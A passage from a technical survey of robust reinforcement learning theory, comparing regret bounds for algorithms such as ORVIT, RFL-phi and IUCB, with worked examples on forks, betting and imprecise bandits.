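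Over many steps, though, moderate shifts multiply. Suppose the agent must pass $n$ forks to reach a final choice. At each fork in training, the agent moves on with probability 1/2, and otherwise the episode ends with a reward of 1. The final choice gives a reward below 1, so the worst case is that the agent always reaches it. A chi-squared radius of 1 allows this, because Nature can raise the probability of moving on at each fork from 1/2 to 1. In training, the agent reaches the final choice only once in $2^n$ episodes on average.

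Until then it has to guess which final action is better, so its robust regret grows in proportion to $K$ for roughly $2^n$ episodes. For large enough $n$, this regret exceeds any bound of the form $\sqrt{K}$ times a fixed power of $H$. ORVIT's chi-squared bound is hard to reconcile with this example. Its bound for relative entropy avoids the conflict only because it contains a factor of $e^{H^2}$. For ten steps this factor is about $10^{43}$, which makes the bound too large to give any guarantee for a feasible training run.

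In experiments on a betting game and the frozen lake, ORVIT had lower robust regret than a non-robust algorithm and needed fewer episodes than the benchmarks, including ORBIT, to reach the same accuracy. These results leave the theoretical question open, because the hard cases involve a critical state that training almost never reaches.

All the bounds in the table grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for problems with continuous or very large state spaces. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) represents values with a class of functions, such as neural networks. Its algorithm, RFL-$\phi$, keeps a set of the functions that fit the data well and uses this set to plan optimistically, rather than computing a separate bonus for each state and action.

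Its regret bound depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension instead of $C$. Roughly, this dimension counts how many times in a row a new policy can reveal an error in a candidate value function that data from earlier policies did not reveal. The dimension is small if functions that agree on past data must also nearly agree elsewhere, and regret then grows more slowly than $K$, regardless of the number of states.

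The paper still assumes that the worst case uses only transitions possible in training, and it notes that learning can take exponentially long without this assumption. The assumption rules out Lu and colleagues' example but not the chain of forks, where every transition is possible and the important ones become rare only in combination.

Another way to handle many states is to assume a linear structure. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes each state and action by $d$ numbers and lets Nature alter the $d$ components of the transition model instead of each state's transitions. The average shortfall of the resulting policies is at most of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt{K}$. The algorithm also penalises policies for departing from a reference policy, such as an established medical practice.

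Exploration is harder with several agents because each agent's results depend on what the others do. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, prove that regret can grow in proportion to $K$ when the support shifts. Even without a support shift, regret can be as large as $\sqrt{K}$ times the square root of the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 for five agents with four actions each.

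### Options with unknown ambiguity sets

In the problems so far, the designer fixes the size of the ambiguity set and the agent learns its centre. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies agents that must learn the set itself. Each option $x$ has a fixed but unknown set $\mathcal{K}(x)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round the agent picks an option and Nature picks any distribution from that option's set. The agent knows only a class of hypotheses about which sets belong to which options.

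An agent that knew the sets could choose the option with the best worst case. Kosoy measures regret over $N$ rounds against that guarantee:

$$N \max_x \min_{P \in \mathcal{K}(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big]$$

Unlike robust regret, this formula includes the rewards the agent actually receives. Its value can be negative because Nature may not choose the worst case.

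For example, suppose one option pays a sure 0.5. Another pays either 1 or nothing, and Nature chooses the probability of the 1 anew each round. Nature must choose a probability of at least $\theta$, and the agent knows that $\theta$ is either 0.6 or 0.3. The uncertain option guarantees the higher expected payoff if $\theta$ is 0.6, and the sure option does if $\theta$ is 0.3.

The average payoff does not reveal $\theta$. If the uncertain option succeeds 80 per cent of the time for 200 rounds, $\theta$ may be 0.6, or it may be 0.3 with Nature not making payoffs as low as it could. The agent does not need to know which, because it can assume that $\theta$ is 0.6 and use the uncertain option until the results contradict that assumption. For 1,000 rounds and a 5 per cent chance of error, a suitable rule is to switch permanently to the sure option if the total payoff after $n$ rounds falls more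 than $2.2\sqrt{n}$ below $0.6n$.

If $\theta$ is 0.6, the agent switches by mistake at most 5 per cent of the time and then loses at most 0.1 per round, so its expected regret is at most 5. If $\theta$ is 0.3 and Nature always chooses 0.3, the agent switches after about 55 rounds, having lost about 11. If Nature chooses 0.8 for 200 rounds and 0.3 after that, the agent switches at about round 500, having collected about 250, the same as it would have from the sure option. The agent falls at most about 13 behind the sure option, whatever Nature chooses.

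An agent that planned for the worse of the two hypotheses would always take the sure 0.5. If $\theta$ were 0.6, it would lose 100 over the 1,000 rounds. The learning agent is pessimistic about what Nature will do under each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. If Nature's choices are always favorable, the agent may never learn $\theta$, but this does no harm.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, extends the upper confidence bound rule to problems of this kind with linearly structured hypotheses. Kosoy proves a general upper bound on its regret and another for problems where the best option's guarantee is clearly better than the next best. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, so regret must sometimes grow at least as fast as $D\sqrt{N}$, where $D$ is the number of features that describe an option. The upper bounds also depend on quantities that describe the geometry of the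 ambiguity sets, and Kosoy proves that regret must grow with some of these quantities in particular cases.

In 2025, Alexander Appel and Kosoy extended the approach to a much wider range of decision problems, including robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they determine when regret can grow as the number of rounds raised to a power less than one. They did not address how to compute such policies efficiently.

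### Losses during training and after it

Robust regret does not measure what happens during training. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time. But Farhat and colleagues want agents to learn directly in the real world, where careless exploration can do irreversible harm. The algorithms' bonuses encourage the trials whose results are least certain, and each episode starts from a fresh state regardless of what happened before.

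The policies used in training may sometimes be very poor, even judged by their robust values. Ghosh, Atia and Wang write in their paper on function approximation that the learner must perform satisfactorily throughout training, but they measure this by total regret. A total regret of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes could mean a shortfall of 0.1 in every episode, or a shortfall of 10 in 100 episodes and none in the rest.

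The final policy can have the same problem. ORVIT returns one of its training policies at random, and the guarantee from He and colleagues also applies to a random mixture of the policies that ORBIT used. If the average shortfall is 0.1, one policy in ten may have a shortfall of 1, and the engineer may draw that one.

After training, the guarantee covers only environments within the chosen radius. If the radius is too small, it excludes changes that really occur, and if it is too large, the policy is needlessly cautious. The right radius cannot be determined from the training data, because they come from only one environment. An agent in Kosoy's setting can correct its beliefs about the ambiguity set while it works, if the true set is among its hypotheses.

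Kosoy's definition of regret includes losses during learning but not missed opportunities. If an option's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that always takes a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 instead has no regret, even if the option's actual success rate is always 1.
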